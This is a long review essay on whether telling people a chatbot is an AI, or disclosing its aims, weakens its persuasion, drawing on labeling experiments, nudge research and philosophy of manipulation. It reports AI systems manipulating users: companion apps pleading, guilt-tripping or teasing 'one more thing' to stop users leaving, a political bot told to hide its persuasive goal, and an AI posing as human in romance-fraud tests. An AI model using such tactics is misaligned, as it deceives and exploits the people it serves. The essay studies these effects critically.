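An argument usually changes people's minds about as much when they know that an AI wrote it as when they don't. Telling them what the AI is trying to make them believe can weaken the argument's effect more. For example, Ruth's AI companion might recommend a supplement for sleep. She can't tell from an AI label whether the supplement works, but learning that the app earns a commission on supplements would give her a reason to check.

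### One message with three labels

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans in July 2024 how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, so that an argument could change their minds. Everyone then read an argument by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and the third was told nothing about who wrote it.

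On average, the argument moved opinions by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the argument was, or whether they would share it. About 95% of the people shown the AI label believed it, as did 89% of those shown the human label, so disbelief in the labels can't explain the result.

The experiment could still have missed a small effect. The argument moved people about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, and the true reduction could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly three points. Among people who believed the label, the estimated reduction was 1.8 points, almost a fifth of the average shift, but this could also be due to chance. The label did seem to matter for older participants, who moved about three points less when the argument was labeled as AI-written than when it was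 labeled as human-written.

Gallegos and colleagues think the fairer comparison is between the AI label and no label, because a law requiring AI labels wouldn't add human labels to everything else. Those two groups differed by 0.1 points, even though only 31% of the people without a label guessed that an AI was the author.

People can also think less of a source without being less influenced by it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

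### Arguing with a chatbot about conspiracy theories

A companion can answer objections, which a single written message can't do. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of labels in a conversation. Each of 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed, or some other belief that most experts reject. They then exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which used facts to argue against the belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert".

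Confidence fell by an average of 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither drop depended significantly on the label or on whether the model was made to write more like a person.

Not everyone in the "expert" group believed a human was typing. In their comments afterwards, 45% clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result, but the test would have been better if more participants had believed the expert was human.

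Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, took more care to deceive people and got a different result. They recruited people in the United States and Britain who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a conspiracy theory about the disease with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some participants thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

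Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when people knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a human. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine. Participants found the supposed AI less neutral than the supposed human and more inclined to force its opinion on them.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when the topic affects their own health, and that the public may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. Their method may also explain part of the difference. They removed 87 people, roughly a third of the human group, who doubted that their partner was human. People who weren't convinced by the argument might have been quicker to suspect a chatbot. If so, the researchers removed some of the people who were hardest to persuade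 from the human group but kept similar people in the AI group. Boissin and colleagues kept the doubters in their main analysis.

If the difference is real, Ruth might be more open to a claim about vaccines from a stranger than from an app. But the chatbot still changed minds on a subject people cared about, even though it was labeled as AI.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Companion laws add a notice to conversations that most users already know are with an AI, rather than offering a choice between an AI and a human. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, tests a notice of this kind. They ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply.

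The 1,500 participants, all adults in the UK, gave their opinion on one of 60 policies. They then chatted with a bot that was supposedly campaigning for that policy, and had to send it at least two messages. The bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing this goal.

One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first had to spend at least ten seconds on a page stating that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", and then saw banners above and below the chat that repeated this. A third group saw the same page with an added warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, along with the position it would argue for, a description of its methods and quotations from some of its instructions, including the one about hiding its goal.

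Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who received no notice and by 13.1 among those who received the identity disclosure. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who had also read what the chatbot was trying to do.

The first two figures are similar, but an experiment can miss a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether any effect of the identity disclosure was negligible. Before collecting data, they decided to treat two groups as practically the same if they differed by less than 3.7 points. Their results were compatible with effects of the disclosure ranging from a 2.0-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase. This whole range was within the limit, so they could conclude that the disclosure made little or no difference, rather than just that they had failed to find one.

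Of the participants who saw the notice, 98% remembered it, but it gave them almost no new information because nearly everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to an AI. The experiment therefore tested whether a notice helps people who already know this. It can't show how much more the chatbot would have persuaded people who thought it was human.

### Why intent is news when identity isn't

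Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat suits him. He already knows that she is human, so a badge saying this wouldn't change what he thinks of the compliment. But if he learns that she earns a commission on every coat, he has a reason to question it.

In their 1994 persuasion knowledge model, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people learn from experience how others try to influence them, and may start to resist a tactic when they recognise it. A disclosure should therefore make more difference if it reveals an aim or tactic people hadn't already noticed than if it only identifies the speaker, as "This is an AI" does.

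The people who read the chatbot's instructions reacted much as this model predicts. They scored 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that it had been trying to influence them, and said they had looked harder for flaws in its arguments. In the chat, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with it, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the identity disclosure. They also felt less warmly toward the chatbot and thought worse of the campaign, but weren't noticeably angrier. They sent slightly more messages than people without a notice, so disclosing the instructions didn't work by driving them away.

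But the chatbot's aim can't have been a complete surprise. People given no notice already scored 4.6 out of 7 for awareness that it was trying to influence them, perhaps because they were hearing from a campaign. The instruction to hide the aim may have struck the third group most, since people who already suspected the aim might still be annoyed to learn that the chatbot was told to hide it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the methods and the concealment together, so they can't tell which mattered most.

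They mention several other limits. They used one model and one style of persuasion, on policies where chatbots had already proved persuasive. They also made everyone talk to the chatbot, whereas a real person could read the warning and close the window. And the effect might fade as people get used to such warnings. (A company could also lie about its instructions, so the researchers want such disclosures to be open to audit.)

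### When disclosing intent makes less difference

Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. *Just the facts*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, reports eight versions of the conversation about conspiracy theories, with 1,297 participants. Telling people that the AI aimed to change their minds didn't make it less effective. According to Nautilus, the researchers also asked participants to try to convince the AI that the theory was true, which should have made it seem less impartial. This made no difference either.

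The persuasion knowledge model can explain this. When a chatbot repeatedly argues against someone's favourite theory, the attempt to persuade is already obvious, so a warning adds little. A chatbot that offers helpful facts about a policy is easier to mistake for a neutral source.

A warning may also fail because people don't think it affects their decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), regular readers of e-books chose a book to keep. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were "sponsored". Of the people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

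Another group used the same kind of chatbot after a warning that it would promote some of the books, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside those books. In this group, 55.5% still chose a promoted book. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, though the results are also compatible with a reduction of about twelve percentage points in the share choosing a promoted book. Some participants may have reasoned that a publisher can pay to promote a good book. The warning also gave less information than the one in the political experiment, because it didn't include the chatbot's instructions.

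People are more resistant to a chatbot's arguments when they think it favours the party they oppose. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, with a politician from that party. The conversation still changed their minds, but 28% less than it did for people who saw no warning. They also wrote more and argued more.

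This warning was about the people behind the chatbot. Ruth may know that a company is behind the app but not think about it. If she thought about the company's interests when the app recommended a supplement, she might argue with it more. But resisting persuasion doesn't always protect people. In this experiment, ChatGPT was arguing for the view most economists hold, so the warning left people with more of their misconceptions.

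Teaching people how language models work may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played a language model being trained. AI agents then tried to persuade them in three situations, including choosing a hotel, and succeeded less often than with people who hadn't done the exercise. Yet those who had done it rated the hotel agent as more persuasive. They may have become better at noticing attempts to persuade them, which, according to the persuasion knowledge model, would make them more resistant.

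Believing that you understand AI doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly followed an assistant's advice more often, though they didn't trust it more. This is only a correlation, and people who use AI a lot may both know more about it and be more used to following its suggestions.

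### Stories that people know are invented

Fiction offers another test of whether knowing the source limits persuasion, because readers of a novel know that the author made it up. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, found that readers who were more absorbed in a story, a state they called transportation, held more of the beliefs it supported. An absorbed reader pictures the scene, feels something about it and pays little attention to anything else. After a story about a murder in a shopping centre, such a reader might think that shopping centres are more dangerous.

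Green and Brock reported that calling a story fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed people were or to what they believed afterwards. One of the experiments gave 258 people different instructions for reading, and those whose instructions made them less absorbed also took on fewer of the story's beliefs. This suggests that absorption causes the change in belief, although people might also enjoy stories more when they already agree with them.

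Appel and Maleckar explain that absorbed readers put little effort into examining a story's claims. They usually think of experiences that fit the story and seldom of arguments against it. The political chatbot's instructions had nearly the opposite effect, making people look for flaws. A later review, Green and Appel (2024), also lists reduced resistance to persuasion among the likely effects of absorption.

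Labeling something as fiction might even make people less critical of it. In *Fact versus fiction labeling* (Green, Garst and colleagues, 2006), 392 students read a speech described as coming from either a real event or a drama. They seemed to read it more critically when they thought it was real, but it was equally persuasive overall under both labels. Character.AI's warning that everything its characters say is made up might have the same effect if it leads users to think there is nothing to check.

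Fiction doesn't always persuade people. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* found that fiction about conspiracies didn't make people more likely to believe in them. Believing something because of a novel isn't always a mistake, since a novelist can invent the people in a town and still be right about what happens when its factory closes.

These results matter for the make-believe view, on which players can carry claims from the game into ordinary life. Suppose Ruth's companion says it has a friend who cut off her family and never regretted it. Ruth knows the friend doesn't exist, but if companions influence people as novels do, she could still come away thinking that people who cut off their families are often happier, and she might remember this the next time her sister calls.

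### Persuasion by warmth or by an existing bond

The political chatbot had instructions to argue logically and avoid emotional appeals. The chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories also relied on evidence, and when Costello and his colleagues told theirs to persuade without evidence, it had no effect. Gallegos and colleagues think labels may make so little difference because a reader can find a factual argument convincing whoever wrote it. They expect an AI label to matter more when a message sounds personal.

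All four views about how companions affect people predict that a label will do little to weaken a factual argument, so these experiments do little to distinguish them. Their predictions differ for messages whose force depends on who is speaking, such as "I've been through this myself, and leaving was the best thing I ever did".

A factual style doesn't guarantee accuracy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from an earlier study, in which the same instructions made GPT-4o more persuasive but less reliable. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under others.

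Methods that change people's opinions may not change their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), persuasion methods that made people feel they had learned more also changed their attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.85, but there was no such link with what people did. Giving them information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes and the worst way to get them to sign a petition. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore miss a label's effect on what people do after the conversation.

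There is less research on whether affection makes an AI more persuasive, and the results are mixed. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether a fictional city should fund the safety budget that experts had recommended for its flood barriers. An AI assistant then gave them arguments against the experts. It was neutral with some people and warm with others, greeting them, praising their questions and using emojis. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, as did explaining things only in terms of the person's job or hobbies. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the neutral one.

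Emojis from an unfamiliar chatbot are a poor test of the influence that could develop over a year of evening conversations, and people may have found them out of place in a discussion of flood barriers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a friendlier chatbot is always more convincing.

A record of being helpful doesn't seem to make an AI much more persuasive either. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. An assistant with a helpful record was more persuasive than one with a mixed record, but not clearly more persuasive than it had been at the first meeting. People were apparently inclined to trust it from the start, so it could lose their trust more easily than gain more.

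Familiarity may even help people resist persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared an AI with people who earned money for persuading others. The AI became less persuasive over the course of the experiment, while the humans didn't. The paper suggests that participants had learned to recognise the AI's style. Those who had resisted its attempts to mislead them also gave in less often later. A year with one companion could make Ruth equally alert to its habits, but the participants were answering questions and had no reason to care what the AI thought of them.

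The sycophantic chatbot in the warning-label trial behaves more like a companion. Some labels disclosed the chatbot's tactic, but they didn't reduce its influence. It may be harder to act on a warning about someone who agrees with you than on one about a campaign to change your mind.

The clearest evidence that a bond with an AI can persuade people comes from research on fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a criminal spends weeks winning a person's trust before asking for money. Participants exchanged messages for seven days with either a human operator or an AI posing as a human. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operator. Participants didn't know they were talking to an AI, however, so the result may not apply to people who do. Repeating the study with an AI that discloses what it is on the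 first day would show how much the AI's success depended on the deception.

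## Can manipulation work on someone who knows about it?

People often give in to a guilt trip even though they recognise it. A man may know that his mother sighs on the phone to make him visit, and still drive over on Sunday. If an AI companion can influence people in the same way, a user could understand its tactics and still stay up late talking to it. But some philosophers would deny that this is manipulation, because they think a person who fully understands a tactic can't be manipulated by it.

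### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which one person intentionally and covertly influences another's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how she makes them. On this account, influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by asking herself what was affecting her. A manipulator can lie, as when someone who wants the house cleaned falsely tells their partner that their mother is coming to visit. But a manipulator can also play on a person's desires or feelings without giving her any false beliefs.

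This definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. A salesman who gives reasons wants the customer to notice them, and a mugger's threat works only if the victim hears it. The definition also explains why people feel played when they discover they have been manipulated. Susser and colleagues argue that once a person knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other when she decides what to do.

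If influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, complete transparency ends manipulation by definition. Proponents of this view consider the objection that people can also tempt each other or make each other feel guilty openly. They suspect that the manipulator in such cases has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed, so this is only attempted manipulation.

Suppose Ruth's companion asks her not to leave. On this view, she would have to know much more than that the app is an AI for the message not to be manipulative. She would have to know that the message is meant to keep her talking, that it does this by making her feel she is hurting someone, and that it exploits her loneliness or her dislike of being rude. If the app has learned that she stays longer when it mentions her sister, she would need to know that too. Susser and colleagues count a strategy as hidden if its target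 isn't conscious of it at the time, so a paragraph in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. She would have to be aware of all this while reading the message.

A crude plea, on the other hand, might need no disclosure. If the app writes "Please don't go, I need you", Ruth can easily work out what the message is for, so on this view it isn't manipulation, even if it keeps her up until one in the morning.

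### Manipulation in the open

Many philosophers find it hard to accept that manipulation can work on someone who knows about it. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* retells an example by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. According to Barnhill, Mike has manipulated her even though he hid nothing.

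Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, influence stops being manipulation as soon as its target notices it. If a company's app sends two users the same plea and only one sees through it, the company has done the same thing to both, so it would be odd to say that it manipulated only one. He worries, too, that the hidden-influence view makes victims partly responsible for preventing manipulation, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be regulating the manipulators.

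Susser and colleagues could reply that the company tried to manipulate both users, and that a government can forbid attempts. But that reply doesn't cover a company that announces a tactic and keeps using it because it still works.

Other definitions allow for open manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief should be true, for instance, and an emotion should suit the situation. Barnhill's definition is similar but adds that the result is typically not in the person's interest. On both accounts, a guilt trip is manipulative if it produces undeserved guilt, whether or not the person notices what is happening.

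By this standard, the companion's plea is a clearer case of manipulation than Mike's. Janice's parents really will worry, and Mike believes she ought to feel guilty about it. If the app feels nothing, Ruth has no reason to feel guilty towards it.

Some tactics don't depend on a mistaken belief or feeling. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and may not change his parents' minds about whether he needs one. In 2025, Noggle suggested that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. Ruth might be sure that she should go to bed and feel no guilt, but still answer the app's third plea because answering is easier than refusing. If manipulation can work like this, knowing about it may not help her much, because she already knows she should go to bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether all manipulative pressure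 works this way.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has to do so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk prefers the word "indifference", because manipulators can plan very carefully. This definition suits companion apps well. A company might train its app to keep conversations going, and the app might learn to beg users to stay without anyone deciding that it should. It would be hard to say that the company hid a strategy it didn't know about, but we could still say that it didn't care how the app kept people talking.

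These definitions matter for the law, since a rule against hidden influence would permit an open but careless plea, while a rule against careless influence would forbid it. However, the definitions can't show whether knowing about a tactic weakens it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, similarly argues that a person can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates her, so researchers need evidence that manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

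### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which would signal to the app that the user is about to go. Between 12% and 23% of conversations in three sets included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

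The researchers then tested six companion apps, collecting 200 of each app's replies to a user saying goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies, so companies can evidently build companions that don't manipulate users who say goodbye.

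Each conversation began with a new account or a fresh chat, so the audit can't show how often the apps would use these tactics on someone like Ruth, who has used hers for a year. The count also depends on what the researchers called manipulative. Their most common category was making the user feel that she was leaving too soon, but a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the companies asked for such replies or they emerged from training.

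To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion they knew was an AI. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit that used this tactic | Average time spent after the reply | Average number of further messages |
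|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hinted that there was "one more thing" to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Described grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanded an answer before the user left | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Suggested the user was leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Said that it needed the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The hint kept them about six times as long, although this added less than a minute and a half. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so some may have been happy to stay. People with their own reason to leave might be harder to delay.

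After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt on reading the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but not why they spent more time, perhaps because they sent a quick complaint and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. These explanations are less certain than the times in the table because people rated their feelings afterwards, and someone who had kept asking Jessie questions might have inferred from this that they had been curious.

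In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked again, equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It made people more curious without making them expect to enjoy themselves more.

People may have felt no guilt partly because they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on closeness. Ruth is attached to her companion, so a plea that had little effect on a stranger could affect her much more.

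Everyone in these experiments knew that Jessie was an AI, so this knowledge doesn't make people immune to such tactics. But because everyone knew, the experiments can't show whether knowing gave them partial protection. The researchers also didn't warn anyone about the tactics beforehand, so the results don't show how people respond to a tactic they expect.

Some participants recognised the tactics without a warning. On Reddit, they called Jessie "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies in an imagined exchange with a companion app. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Those who read the needy reply or the one about grabbing the user's arm were much more inclined to stop using the app, but those who read the hint were not.

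De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the hint may keep people talking without their noticing it. The ratings in their study fit a slightly different explanation, that people can see the hint is manipulative but don't much mind. If so, telling people about it may make little difference.

### Whether it helps that nobody is hurt

If the app feels nothing, Ruth could ignore its plea and leave with a clear conscience. The question is whether people use this freedom.

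One participant was dismissive, answering Jessie's plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". But many others were considerate. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which participants had written back after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Among those who had read that Jessie needed them, 54% were polite. One reassured Jessie, "You take care of yourself too." Another, whom Jessie had supposedly grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after eight.

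We would expect this if social responses are automatic. But being polite in a chat window takes little effort, and participants may have expected the researchers to read what they wrote. The percentages also exclude everyone who left without sending another message, even though those people were acting most clearly on the knowledge that they weren't talking to a person.

The table gives some support to the idea that knowledge helps. Of the five replies, the needy one, which depends most on someone being hurt, kept people for the shortest time, while the hint, which works even if nobody is hurt, kept them longest. The belief-based view of emotion predicts this pattern. However, a human stranger who said after 15 minutes that they existed solely for you would probably drive you away too, so the needy reply may have done badly for reasons unrelated to Jessie being an AI. To find out, researchers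 would have to repeat the experiment with some participants who believed that Jessie was human.

Knowing that nobody is hurt may help Ruth most before the plea arrives. She could close the app without saying goodnight, which would be rude to a friend but may harm nobody when done to an app. The app would then have no goodbye to respond to, though it could still send her a notification.

### Nudges that people know about

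Researchers running experiments on nudges have varied what people know about them. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost. The most common kind is a default, the option that applies if a person does nothing. In 2009, the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges typically "work best in the dark", which suggests that telling people about a nudge should weaken it.

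Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are about to Be Nudged*, tested whether telling people about a default weakens its influence. Participants completed an imagined advance directive, a form stating what treatment they would want if they were dying and too ill to say. For five treatments, such as dialysis, the form already had either "accept" or "decline" ticked, which people could change. Without a warning, 47% of answers declined treatment when that was the default, compared with 30% when accepting was the default, a difference of 17 percentage points. When the researchers explained the defaults beforehand, the difference was about 10 points.

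The warning may therefore have weakened the default's effect, but it didn't remove it. The researchers also told the other participants about the defaults afterwards and let them choose again on a blank form. The default they had first seen still made a difference of 11 points. People may have stuck to their earlier answers to be consistent, or the default may have changed what they thought they wanted. The choices were hypothetical, however, and the participants were highly educated.

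Steffel, Williams and Pogacar later tested a real choice in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, by offering free hot chocolate at a university. A sign explained how the default was meant to influence people, yet 90% had whipped cream when it came automatically and only 2% did when they had to ask for it. In another experiment, people imagined renting a flat from a landlord who wanted them to choose energy-saving features. Explaining the default before they chose didn't weaken its effect, even when the landlord admitted he wanted a tax break. But the explanation did make people think he had behaved more ethically, and they were more willing to deal with him again.

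*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that announced nudges changed behaviour at least as much as unannounced ones. Announcing a nudge even seemed to strengthen it, but this extra effect disappeared when the analysis was limited to the few studies that included a group without any nudge. Such a group matters because the announcement can influence people by itself. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes an experiment in which the disclosure appeared to affect people more than the default did.

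Disclosure does sometimes change people's choices. Michaelsen reports that disclosing a default reduced the share of people who gave part of a bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. He also warns that many participants didn't understand the disclosures. In several studies, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about them. Some people also notice defaults that nobody has pointed out. If a disclosure adds little to what people know, its failure to change their choices doesn't show that knowledge is useless.

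Nearly nine tenths of the results that Bruns and colleagues combined concern defaults, which people may have no reason to resist even when they know about them. Someone who doesn't much care about whipped cream, for example, loses nothing by accepting what she gets. Ruth does have a reason to resist her companion's plea, because she wants to go to bed. A warning might therefore help her more than it helped the people buying time with a ticked box, much as disclosing a political chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence. But unlike a political argument, the plea gives her no claims to examine.

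A company might even benefit from admitting how it tries to influence people. *Transparent by choice* reports two studies, with 364 participants, in which people followed a default more often when the person who set it had voluntarily disclosed its purpose. If Ruth's companion told her that its makers had trained it to ask her to stay, she might be touched by the honesty and stay a little longer.

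Steffel and colleagues think that defaults draw people's attention to the reasons for accepting them, and that disclosure fails because people don't know how to counteract this. They found that defaults had less influence when people had to say why they preferred one option or the other. A companion app could similarly ask Ruth, before answering her goodnight, whether she would rather keep talking or go to bed, and why. If she typed that she had to be up at six, she would have that reason in front of her when the app pleaded with her to stay.

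## Do people feel better protected than they are?

People who think they are immune to an influence have little reason to guard against it. Suppose Ruth sees a notice that her companion is an AI, and it makes her feel safe from the companion's pleas but no better at resisting them. She might then not bother to turn off its goodnight messages, and end up worse off than if she had never seen the notice. Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues, who ran the warning-label trial with a sycophantic chatbot, write in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

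### Measuring confidence and influence separately

The worry is that a notice makes people feel safer but leaves them just as easy to influence. Neither a survey about how safe people feel nor an experiment that measures only persuasion can test both parts of that worry. To test both, researchers have to ask people how much they expect a companion to influence them and then measure how much it does.

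Imagine that a company lets researchers control how its app answers a goodbye. On a random half of the nights, the app just says goodnight, and on the others it pleads with the user to stay. The plea's actual influence on a user is how much longer she stays on the nights when it pleads. Before the study starts, each user predicts this difference for herself. A random half of the users see a notice that the app is an AI before they make their prediction and again each night. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

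| Users | Extra minutes they predict | Extra minutes they stay |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 6 | 10 |
| Notice, if it creates false security | 3 | 10 |
| Notice, if it really protects people | 3 | 7 |
| Notice, if it does nothing | 6 | 10 |

Users who see no notice underestimate how long the plea will keep them by four minutes, so they are overconfident even without one. If a notice creates false security, users predict a shorter stay but stay just as long, and the error grows to seven minutes. If the notice protects them, they feel safer because they do leave sooner. Telling these cases apart requires both the predictions and the actual times, because predictions fall with either false security or real protection, and actual times stay the same whether the notice creates false security or does nothing.

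Researchers need to compare each user's prediction with what that user does, because averages can hide mistakes. If one user predicts that she will leave at once but stays ten minutes, and another predicts ten minutes but leaves at once, the average prediction is correct even though both users were wrong. Making a prediction may also change what people do, since a user who has said she will leave at once may want to prove it. Researchers should check for this by including some users who make no prediction.

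### How well people judge their own susceptibility

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the "third-person effect", people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. Researchers have found it many times since. If nearly everyone in a group thinks the others are more easily swayed, many of them must be mistaken. But they could be overestimating how easily others are swayed while judging themselves correctly, so the effect alone doesn't show that people feel safer than they are.

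People may also make an exception for someone they trust. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest, cites medical research from 1998 in which many people accepted that gifts and payments might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being influenced. Ruth could likewise believe that companion apps manipulate their users but think hers is different.

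Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether correcting people's confidence makes them harder to fool. In three experiments, reported in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), they taught people to spot advertisements that rely on a fake authority, such as an actor posing as an expert. After the training, people found these advertisements less persuasive and those with genuine experts more persuasive. In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants that they were vulnerable to fake experts, and showed others that a fake expert had just fooled them. Those who were shown that they had been fooled resisted the fake experts best.

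A notice that a companion is an AI gives Ruth no evidence about how she responds to it. She might learn more from a message saying that she stayed up twenty minutes longer on nights when the app asked her to, but the company would have to be willing to send it.

A suggestion may influence people even when they are warned which way it is meant to sway them. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, he and Don Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, and told others that it was random. Students who saw high suggestions gave higher answers than those who saw low ones, and the warnings made no significant difference, even though accurate answers improved a student's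 chance of winning $100. According to Cain, most people deny that random numbers influence them in this way.

### When disclosure leaves people worse off

Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue that advisers who have admitted a conflict of interest may feel free to give more biased advice, and may also exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say.

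In the experiment, 147 students acted as either estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins, or advisers, who could examine each jar closely and suggest a value. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group the advisers did too, but in the other two groups the advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high. In one of these two groups, the estimators saw a note about this incentive in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

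The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who wanted high guesses suggested an average of $20.16 when their incentive wasn't disclosed and $24.16 when it was. Estimators seemed to discount the advice by about $2.50 more after the disclosure, though this could have been due to chance, and the extra discount didn't offset the extra $4 of exaggeration. Their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

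Most people in the experiment undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than a student's own guess, and ignoring it could cost money. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices from detailed information about the houses. Advisers again exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, suggesting an average of about $255,000, compared with $236,000 when they didn't. Cain reports similar effects on people's earnings.

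These experiments don't show that the estimators felt falsely secure. Nobody asked them how safe they felt, and if anything they seem to have become more suspicious. The estimators were worse off because the advisers changed their advice. Telling users that a companion chatbot is artificial might similarly ease its designers' consciences and make them more willing to let it plead with users. No study has tested whether companion companies behave this way.

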